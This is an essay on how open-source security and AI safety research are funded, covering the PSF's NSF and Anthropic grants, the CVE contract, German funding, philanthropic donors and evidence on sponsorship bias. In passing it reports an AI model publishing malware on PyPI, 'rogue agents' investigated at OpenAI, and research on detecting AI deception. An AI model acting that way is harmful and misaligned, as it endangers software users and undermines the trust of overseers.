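### Anthropic's gift of the same amount

Eleven weeks later, the PSF announced that Anthropic would give it $1.5 million over two years. The money would help pay for tools that automatically review every package uploaded to PyPI, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*. The NSF application had proposed the same kind of review. The PSF currently acts mostly after somebody reports a malicious package.

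The terms that the PSF has described are very different:

| | NSF grant (declined) | Anthropic's gift |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1.5 million | $1.5 million over two years |
| Purpose | A specific security project | Mainly security, but also running costs and community grants |
| Limits on the PSF's other work | No programmes that promote DEI | None announced |
| Repayment | NSF could reclaim money already spent | None announced |

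The Python Software Foundation (PSF) wrote that Anthropic's gift would also support PyPI's infrastructure, paid developers and community grants. The gift can therefore fund the kind of community work that the NSF's terms put at risk. The public knows the NSF's terms because the PSF objected to them, but the agreement with Anthropic may contain terms that the PSF did not mention.

Anthropic has an interest in the work. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*, reports that Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, so Anthropic-funded security staff may have to deal with attacks by the company's own models. If there were another such attack, the PSF would have to decide how openly to criticise a company whose gift it might want renewed.

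So far the Python Software Foundation (PSF) seems to choose its own priorities. Its *Announcing the PSF Security Roadmap for Python and PyPI* (2026) lists four for 2027: removing malware with less staff time, recovering from a break-in at PyPI or Python.org, handling more vulnerability reports, and preparing for quantum computers that could break current encryption. The first three would help Anthropic along with nearly everyone else who uses Python, and the fourth has no obvious connection with Anthropic's business.

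The larger concern is how much of the Python Software Foundation (PSF)'s security team depends on AI companies. According to the PSF's *Announcing new Security Developer at the PSF* (2026), Anthropic's support made it possible to hire Brett Smith, who joined two existing security engineers. Linuxiac's *Python Software Foundation Receives $1.5 Million From Anthropic* reports that Alpha-Omega, which Anthropic also backs, pays for those two posts. The team now handles three to four times as many vulnerability reports as a year earlier, and the amount of malware on PyPI has risen by 60 percent. If the companies stopped paying, the team could hardly manage this work with fewer people.

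### The night the CVE contract nearly ran out

The CVE programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. Without shared numbers, a hospital with three security tools might count one flaw three times, or fail to see that an update it had installed fixed a flaw listed under another name. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

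In April 2025, MITRE warned that the contract was about to expire. Yosry Barsoum of MITRE wrote that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, the makers of security tools and teams responding to attacks. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but would get no new entries after 16 April (*Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database*, 2025). CISA was facing deep cuts to its budget and staff at the time.

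CISA extended the contract on the evening of 15 April. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* gives the contract's value as $57.8 million and reports that it already included an option to continue until 16 March 2026. CISA could therefore have prevented the crisis by using the option sooner, or by telling MITRE that it would, without negotiating a new contract.

The scare led others to look for alternatives. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* describes rival organisations forming to replace the programme, and CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* reports the creation of a non-profit CVE Foundation to give it a more stable home. A foundation with many donors could survive the loss of one. But software companies would be among the most likely donors, and the catalogue lists flaws in their products. Government funding avoids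 that conflict, which is a good reason to repair the existing arrangement instead of abandoning it.

CISA and MITRE later renegotiated the contract to remove the expiry date that had caused alarm, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Unnamed sources said the programme appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. In January 2026 the CVE board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and CISA told CSO Online that the programme was "fully funded". A protected budget line would be an improvement, though the programme still depends on one government.

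The rescue came just before the surge in AI-generated reports, which maintainers would have found even harder to sort without a common numbering system.

### Germany pays for maintenance

The US contest paid for new technology, but open-source projects also need money for routine work such as reviewing changes and releasing updates. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has funded such work since 2022, at first as the Sovereign Tech Fund. In the forum thread that opens with the Python Software Foundation's *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal*, one participant pointed out that the German fund was already paying the salary of Python's release manager.

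Demand for the money far exceeds supply. When the fund was becoming an agency, it had received 500 applications worth €114 million and had provided €23.5 million, about a fifth of the amount requested. heise's *More than funding* adds that the next federal budget was due to raise the funding to €29 million. Nestor (2026), in *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development*, puts the total at over €24.6 million for more than 60 projects, including the PSF, FreeBSD and Drupal, or at most about €410,000 per project. This total is probably out of date, because it is so close to the earlier one.

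The Sovereign Tech Agency is now piloting a similar fund for the European Union. Its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* asked developers and users around the world to name up to three important technologies and explain the problems they face. It covered components that other software is built on and excluded products that serve only one vendor's customers. The agency will use the answers to choose projects for closer evaluation, but naming a project was not an application and guaranteed nothing. A survey like this can identify neglected components whose maintainers have no time to write a proposal. It may also favour projects with many loyal users willing to fill it in.

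In return for its money, the agency wants the public to keep access to the code. Software Heritage (2026), a French archive of source code, agreed with the agency in January to preserve every critical project the fund supports. This places little burden on projects and protects their users if the original site disappears. The PSF is also a recipient, which suggests that the German terms contain nothing like the NSF's clause, since the PSF would presumably have refused that too.

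German and European funders also have political aims. Projects in the EU survey had to be relevant to member states and fit the EU's open-source strategy, although their developers could live anywhere. These conditions affect which software gets funded, but they don't restrict what recipients do with the rest of their time and money.

A full European fund would be much larger. Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) describes a proposal for at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year. It also cites an agency survey of more than 500 maintainers, a third of whom were unpaid. A study by the think tank OFE makes the case for such a fund. GitHub, which helped pay for the study, and the Sovereign Tech Agency, which contributed to it, could both benefit from its recommendations. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but it means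 that company money also helped shape the argument for public funding.

### Political interference at the NSF

Later events made the PSF's caution look reasonable. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reported that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had initiated the cancellation of NSF grants and that the White House had also marked awards to cut. Three days later, the American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Removal of Language Prohibiting Political Interference in NSF Grants* (2026) objected that the NSF had deleted the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The association has a stake in the dispute because many of its members rely on public research money, but the deleted rule protected researchers in every field.

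Knott (2026), in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*, reports that the NSF also dropped a plan to make grants easier to cancel and to restrict spending on publication costs. The spending restriction could have made it harder for researchers to publish their results for anyone to read. A company can also withdraw support for political or commercial reasons, but it has less power to change the rules for a whole field at once.

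### Speed, continuity and choice of topic

The PSF spent about nine months on its NSF application and received nothing, while the number of vulnerability reports was rising. The wait for Anthropic's gift after that failure was much shorter, but the PSF did not announce the new security developer until nearly ten months after the gift. Even when money arrives quickly, a foundation still needs time to find and hire people. CISA's extension of the CVE contract took effect overnight because MITRE already had the staff and systems in place. For urgent problems, keeping existing teams funded therefore helps more than shortening application forms.

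Governments can offer longer commitments than companies usually do, but often choose not to. Anthropic's gift lasts two years, and many of Alpha-Omega's engineers have six-month contracts. The CVE programme has run for 26 years, but it nearly stopped because a contract option had not been used. The UK's Alignment Project did not open its planned second round in 2026. A public programme is most secure when it has a regular place in the budget and its funder must give long notice before ending it.

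Public funders have the clearest advantage in choosing topics. DARPA was able to make seven teams give away their systems, and the Sovereign Tech Agency can pay for maintenance that brings no publicity. A government could also fund a study of whether AI companies should send fewer bug reports, which Alpha-Omega's backers have little reason to do. That freedom has limited use if officials can cancel the study because they dislike its conclusions. The people who choose and renew grants therefore need protection from ministers as well as from companies.

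The PSF could refuse the NSF's terms because it had other income. A volunteer project with no other offer of funding would have had to accept the terms or go without.

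## Foundation funding: independence from industry, dependence on few donors

A charitable foundation usually has no AI product to sell, and a new government can't simply cancel its grants. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs the largest funder of AI safety work, said groups like Redwood Research "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy. But one couple provides most of the money, and much of the new money comes from shares in AI companies.

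### How foundations choose what to fund

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, supplies the money, and Coefficient's staff recommend how to spend it. According to Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed as much as in all of 2025.

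Some grants come from open calls. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for anything from computing credits to the launch of a new organisation. Coefficient also renews past grants, and sometimes its staff decide that an organisation should exist and recruit someone to found it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, explains that recruiting founders takes much more staff time per dollar and that Coefficient closed one of its open calls to make room for it. Recruiting founders may fill important gaps sooner, but an open call lets strangers propose ideas the staff hadn't thought of.

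Coefficient relies on its own experts to judge proposals, and a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to agree to give $10 million towards an institute he founded. By contrast, the Python Software Foundation spent about nine months on its NSF application before withdrawing it over the terms. The disadvantage of Coefficient's approach is that a very large grant can depend on what two people overlook.

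Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, works more like an academic funder. In its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, it offered grants of two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million, for one to three years. Its staff and outside reviewers judge proposals against a published research agenda. A smaller call, listed in Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026), offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and reduce deception by AI models.

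Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, at 10 percent. Suppose a laboratory needs $900,000 for researchers and computing, and its university normally adds 50 percent, or $450,000, for indirect costs. If the cap applies to the laboratory's direct costs, the foundation would pay only $90,000 of the indirect costs, and the university would have to cover the other $360,000 or turn the grant down. The cap directs more of the money to research, but it favours institutions that can afford to subsidise the work.

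Foundations also differ in how much freedom they give recipients. A project grant pays for an agreed piece of work, while general support lets an organisation choose its own topics. General support gives a donor less control over individual findings, but the recipient still has to persuade the donor to renew it.

### One funder's share of the field

*AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough estimates for 11 funders, made in mid-2026. The six largest by expected giving, apart from a new fund, are:

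| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

By these estimates, Coefficient provided about 70 percent of the 2025 total for all 11 funders, and the share is nearly the same using Coefficient's own lower figure of $351 million. Its expected share for 2026 is about 56 percent. The totals leave out governments and companies, and they count some money twice because some of the funders give to each other.

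In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and it asked other donors to correct the two funders' blind spots. As an example, it admitted that it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. It also said that Good Ventures turns down some work that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, and that some conservative policy groups might not suit Good Ventures.

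Staff shortages at a funder this large affect the whole field. A commenter on the recruitment post asked why money was unspent when well-known safety groups could use millions more. The reply was that some groups were waiting for Coefficient to investigate them, and that others wanted money from different donors, which was scarcer.

Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any one source. If a group caps Coefficient's share at half its budget, each extra dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another from Coefficient. This cap protects the group's independence but can also keep the group very small.

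### Adding up Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI would be much smaller under such a limit. In November 2026, Epoch AI listed nine grants from Coefficient:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improving FrontierMath |
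| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Tracking data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | |

The other donations with a stated amount add up to $2,211,000, bringing the total to $50,056,707, of which Coefficient gave about 96 percent. Its share was already 93 percent before the large grant in October. More than half of the remaining $2.2 million came from Jaan Tallinn, directly or through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances. If Epoch had capped Coefficient's share at half, it would have received about $4.4 million from these donors instead of $50 million.

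Epoch leaves out gifts under $70,000 and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences. It lists paid work separately, without prices, including FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned. The 96 percent is therefore Coefficient's share of donations with published amounts, not of Epoch's total income. Coefficient's share would fall to 80 percent only if the missing income came to almost $10 million. That is possible, since Epoch names 13 clients, but Coefficient would still be by far its largest funder.

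About 93 percent of Coefficient's money was for general support, so Epoch could spend it largely as it chose. Coefficient also has no AI model for Epoch to rank. It is a much safer main funder for a benchmark than OpenAI would be, although Epoch would presumably find it hard to publish a harsh study of Coefficient's own grants.

### What would happen if the donor left

Coefficient's staff recommended a renewal of $68 million over three years, and the October grant is almost exactly a third of that. Epoch is using the renewal to roughly triple its capacity. Epoch's other listed donors gave $646,000 in 2026, equal to about ten days of Coefficient's funding at the new rate.

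If Coefficient stopped giving in 2029, Epoch would probably have to lay off most of its staff or sell far more of its services. AI companies are already among its clients and could easily afford to buy more, so losing a foundation's money could make Epoch more dependent on the companies it measures. A three-year commitment at least gives it time to look for other donors.

Coefficient Giving has already left one related field. Its call for work on AI and forecasting closed on 7 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, it announced in its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund. It promised to finish evaluating the proposals but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. Researchers who had spent weeks on an application could do little about the change in its priorities.

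Its plans can also change in the other direction. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but it is now on course to nearly triple. This helps grantees, but an organisation that doubles its staff in a good year then depends on that funding continuing.

More donors would help, and Coefficient is recruiting them. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion across all causes, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. This makes Coefficient less dependent on Good Ventures, but if the same staff advise all the donors, a rejected applicant still doesn't get a second, independent review.

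### Coefficient's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reports that he also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, also have a financial tie to Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-generated page that needs confirmation from a better source. In 2025 they reportedly moved an Anthropic stake worth $500 million into a non-profit vehicle. If so, they can't spend the gains on themselves, but they will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

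The most direct accusation comes from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Elmore as saying that Coefficient does not fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer discloses that Coefficient is also its own main funder.

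A rejection doesn't prove a motive, because Coefficient turns down many proposals, including some it considers good, and may think that PauseAI's campaign won't work. Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that Coefficient lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Those answers would be more convincing if Coefficient published its main donors' holdings in AI companies.

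Coefficient Giving's rules for staff are fairly strict. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. The legal team can then require an independent reviewer, disclosure to the people approving the grant, or complete withdrawal from the decision. Employees may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and Coefficient discourages them from joining grantees' boards. The policy's public summary covers only team members and doesn't mention donors' investments.

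Friendships and marriages are common in such a small field. Berger disclosed in a footnote to the annual letter that his wife had joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient funds. Some of MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* trainees work inside Coefficient, where their work can include processing proposals and drafting part of a future call. Their supervisors include Jake Mendel, a former Apollo Research scientist who helped recommend more than $70 million for Redwood. These people have an advantage over generalist officials because they understand the research, but they may also share assumptions with the people they fund, which rules about disclosing relationships can't correct.

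### New donors with AI shares

Anthropic's employees could soon become some of the field's largest donors. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer estimated in March 2026 that this would be worth about $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation then. Karnofsky has written that employees "could be a major source of donations" for non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. METR has rules against such gifts, but Transformer found no published policy on them at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI.

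TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a different objection, that the budget for checking AI companies will rise and fall with their share prices. It cites a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees will have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10 percent a year, all causes together would receive $37 billion, or $18.5 billion if AI shares halved. Safety groups might then have to lay off staff just as struggling developers were cutting corners.

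Foundations can prevent much of this by selling shares early and keeping several years' worth of grant money in safer investments, but donors who expect AI shares to keep rising may not want to sell. For now, Coefficient's money comes mostly from Facebook, not AI companies.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of a funder whose wealth depends on the industry it wants others to check. It controls OpenAI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, having started the year with about $14 million. These figures come from a New York Times report on its tax filing, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

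The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Over eight months in 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million of that, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. The $1 billion is only 0.6 percent of the foundation's assets.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba announced that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba, who heads this programme, co-founded OpenAI. The foundation plans to support independent testing of AI models, new industry standards and basic safety research.

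If the foundation funded an evaluator whose report on an OpenAI model lowered the company's value by 1 percent, the foundation's holdings would fall by about $1.7 billion, nearly 13 times the $130 million in grants. This could influence the evaluator even if the foundation's staff never think about it, because the evaluator can do the same calculation before asking for a renewal. An organisation that refuses money from AI companies, as METR does, would also have to decide whether that policy covers a foundation that controls one.

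The foundation's spokesperson has responded to questions about its wealth by saying that the shares will serve its mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. Zaremba argues that developers' own safety work is not enough and that society needs independent institutions to evaluate models. Both replies are reasonable but incomplete. Unlike other donors, the foundation could also use its control of OpenAI to make the company give access to the evaluators the foundation funds and let them publish. A grant with those terms would be more useful than money alone. The foundation could reduce the remaining conflict of interest by letting an outside panel choose the evaluators and by committing several years of funding in advance.

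### Refusing company money or publishing every gift

The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it. Since mid-2022 it has refused corporate donors, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, and relied on foundations, which it names on its website. Their grants generally support its broad goals rather than specific projects, and it doesn't let funders dictate its topics or findings.

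The policy suits AI Now because its main work is policy research. It can criticise a company's market power without access to an unreleased model, so it loses less by refusing the company's support than a technical evaluator would. However, the ban as stated covers corporate donors but not foundations that hold technology shares, so readers still have to look up where each foundation's money comes from.

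MATS accepts some help from AI companies and discloses it. *Financial Transparency* lists the donor, date and amount of each cash gift, down to one of $400. It also lists free services, usually with an estimated value: $35,000 in credits from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 in credits from Google in 2025, and $120,000 in access to OpenAI's products in 2026. Google's credits equalled about half a percent of MATS's cash donations in 2025, so MATS could easily have managed without them.

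The same list shows a much larger dependence on Coefficient. In 2025, Coefficient and Good Ventures gave MATS $20,011,710 of its $20,891,404 in cash donations, or 96 percent, up from about 65 percent in 2024. Their gifts grew roughly fivefold between the two years, while gifts from all other donors fell from about $2.2 million to $0.9 million.

MATS trains many people who later work at AI companies, which is probably a stronger tie to those companies than the small gifts they give it. But anyone who suspects a donor of influencing the programme can see how much that donor gave and when. Epoch could be as transparent by lowering its $70,000 disclosure threshold and publishing what its corporate clients pay.

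## Does sponsorship change what research finds?

A donor list like the one MATS publishes shows who could have influenced a piece of research, but not whether anyone did. Finding out requires comparing many company-sponsored studies with many similar ones that companies didn't sponsor. The best measurements come from medicine because it has thousands of both.

### What medicine has measured

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published the main comparison in 2017. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

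The reviewers expressed each difference as a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
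| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Blinding is adequate | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independent trials find that a drug works, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. If bias explains the whole difference, 14 of those 64 favourable results, or roughly one in five, are due to sponsorship. Sponsorship is therefore a reason to check a trial more carefully, but not to ignore it. The figure for harms is very uncertain because it comes from only four papers. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

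The gap might also arise because companies choose more promising drugs to test. A firm may pay for a large trial only when it expects the drug to work, while a public agency may pay for trials where doctors are unsure. Sismondo argues that the gap must be industry bias because nothing suggests that other funders push results in a consistent direction, but this difference in selection could produce a gap even if no funder biased the results. The reviewers also found that conclusions disagreed with a paper's own results more often in sponsored studies, which the choice of drugs would not explain.

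### Why quality checks miss the bias

Reviewers normally judge a trial by its procedures, including whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments, followed patients to the end and reported every planned outcome. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on these points. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

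A trial can pass all these checks and still have a design that favours the sponsor. If a company compares its new painkiller with half the usual dose of an older one, perfect blinding won't make the comparison fair. Sismondo lists other choices that can bias a result, including which patients to enrol, how long to run the trial and what to count as success. Merck used most of these techniques in its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib.

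Companies can also choose which trials to publish. If five of a company's ten trials succeed and it publishes those five and one failure, readers see a success rate of 83 percent instead of 50. This can happen even when each published trial is flawless. According to Sismondo, antidepressant trials with positive results were much more likely to be published than those with negative results.

In medicine, companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most industry-sponsored trials, according to Sismondo, who estimates that 70 to 75 percent of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 highly cited trials with industry money. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of those that industry funded alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The difference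 is consistent with the idea that sponsors' control affects results, though both rates are probably high partly because successful trials attract citations.

The medical ratios therefore don't apply directly to most AI security sponsorship. A company that pays OWASP $35,000 for a logo has much less control than a drug company that runs its own trial. The closer parallels are a developer's tests of its own model and the evaluations it commissions.

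### Which questions researchers ask

Tobacco companies are the best-documented example of funders misleading the public by paying for sound research. Their Council for Tobacco Research boasted in 1986 that it had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often decided what to fund. They rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

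A funder can have a similar effect without rejecting anyone's findings. Suppose ten researchers study a product. Five use methods that tend to find harm, and five use methods that tend not to. Each publishes two papers a year. If a company then funds the second five so that they can each publish four papers a year, the share of reassuring papers rises from half to two thirds, although nobody has changed their mind or done anything dishonest. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial selection".

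Research on social media shows a pattern consistent with sponsors influencing which topics get studied. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Industry ties were unusually common in papers on how people share misinformation, and rare in papers on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Research on users' behaviour threatens a platform less than research on its design. But the study can't show whether company money led researchers to these topics or went to people who were already interested in them.

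*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on AI safety. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities, and classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Company research had become concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias had come to be done mainly at universities.

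They also searched all the papers' titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives these rates:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
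| False statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed systems, but the table supports a narrower claim. Relative to their output, companies published about a third as much as universities on misinformation but twice as much on models that get facts or code wrong. Commercial incentives would produce this pattern, because customers notice those errors, while misinformation mostly harms other people. Both groups gave little attention to persuasion. The numbers are small, though, with only eight company papers on misinformation.

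The study compares researchers by employer rather than by sponsor, so some of the university authors may have had company grants. Companies may also study misinformation without publishing the results. The study provides measured evidence that AI companies' own researchers choose different safety topics from academics, but the effect of company grants on academics' topics is inferred from other fields. In security, the evidence consists of individual cases, such as the 2017 OWASP draft.

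### What results they report

Technology companies hold most of the data about what their products do, which gives them a power that tobacco companies lacked. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* argues from selected examples and doesn't measure how often companies misuse this power, but the examples show how a study that looks honest could favour the company.

Studies involving Meta's researchers, for example, have used different thresholds for statistical significance. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, they accepted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 10 percent of the time. In a study of the 2020 US election that they conducted with academics, leaving Facebook was associated with a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5 percent, but it rose to 7.6 percent after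 the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes. They treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

Correcting for the number of outcomes tested was good practice. If no real effects exist, a study that tests 20 outcomes at the 5 percent level will still find one by chance, on average. The objection is that Meta's researchers were less strict when measuring a benefit. But two studies with different aims are weak evidence that the company chose its standards to favor its own interests.

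Another example from the election research is harder to excuse. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues report that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms during the study period. They compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The published papers did not mention the measures, so the journals' reviewers could not take them into account. The academics doing the election research had registered their plans in advance, but that couldn't protect them from a change they didn't control.

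An AI developer has a similar opportunity when an outside evaluator tests a model on the developer's computers, since the developer could change the model or its filters without the evaluator knowing. That possibility is a reason to verify which version the evaluator tested, but it isn't evidence that any developer has secretly made such a change.

Nobody appears to have made a comparison like Cochrane's for AI safety. It would be difficult because drug trials within one area often measure the same outcome, while AI evaluators use different tests, settings and versions of a model. A single gap between a company's score and an independent one, as with o3 on FrontierMath, can have innocent causes, so a fair comparison would need many pairs of sponsored and independent evaluations of the same model on the same test. Until someone collects them, the claim that sponsors bias the results of AI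 safety research rests on evidence from medicine and on the opportunities companies have to influence results.

### How they word the conclusions

A study's conclusions don't always match its results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal experiments on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The industry-sponsored experiments found smaller benefits, yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies (95 percent) reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others (75 percent). With so few studies, chance could just about explain that difference.

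The smaller benefits in sponsored studies show that companies don't always inflate results. A company may want a cautious estimate from animal studies because it will lose a great deal of money if the drug later fails in people. Once the drug is on sale, the company has more reason to want favorable results. An AI developer might likewise welcome a harsh test result while it can still fix the model, but dislike the same result after release.

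The evidence on wording in AI research consists of individual incidents. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research and required those working on certain topics to consult its policy and public relations teams. In 2026 the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in edited the tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. Neither case involved sponsorship, but both show that companies can affect how AI research reads even when the findings stay the same.

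Bias in how conclusions are worded would be easier to measure than bias in the results. Researchers could remove the conclusions from sponsored and unsponsored AI evaluations, ask readers to write new ones from the results, and compare them with the published conclusions.

### Counting grants and citations

Much of the research on technology companies' influence counts how many academics they fund or how often other researchers cite the work. These counts measure how far company money reaches, but not whether it biases findings.

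The best-known survey, by Abdalla and Abdalla, covered 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among those who had written about AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had. The count rose to 32 of 33 when they included professors who had worked for such a company or had their graduate studies funded by one.

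The ethics researchers in the study were no more likely to have company funding than AI professors in general. Of the 83 AI professors with known funding, 48 had received company money, also 58 percent. This weakens the suggestion that drew attention to the study, that companies were paying their critics. The survey also lacked information on 118 professors, and if none of them had company funding, the overall share would fall to 29 percent. The data end in 2020, before the chatbot boom, and cover only four rich universities.

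*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, December 2025) examined the acknowledgements in a much larger sample of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. It found that companies had funded about 10 percent of the papers.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 |
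| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 |

The typical company-funded paper had nearly twice as many citations as one with public or non-profit money. This may be because companies fund people who are already famous, or pay for tools that everyone then has to cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. The study also counts a paper that exposes a flaw in the sponsor's model the same as one that praises the model. So it can't show that company-funded work is biased. It does show that such work gets more attention, which would make any bias more damaging.

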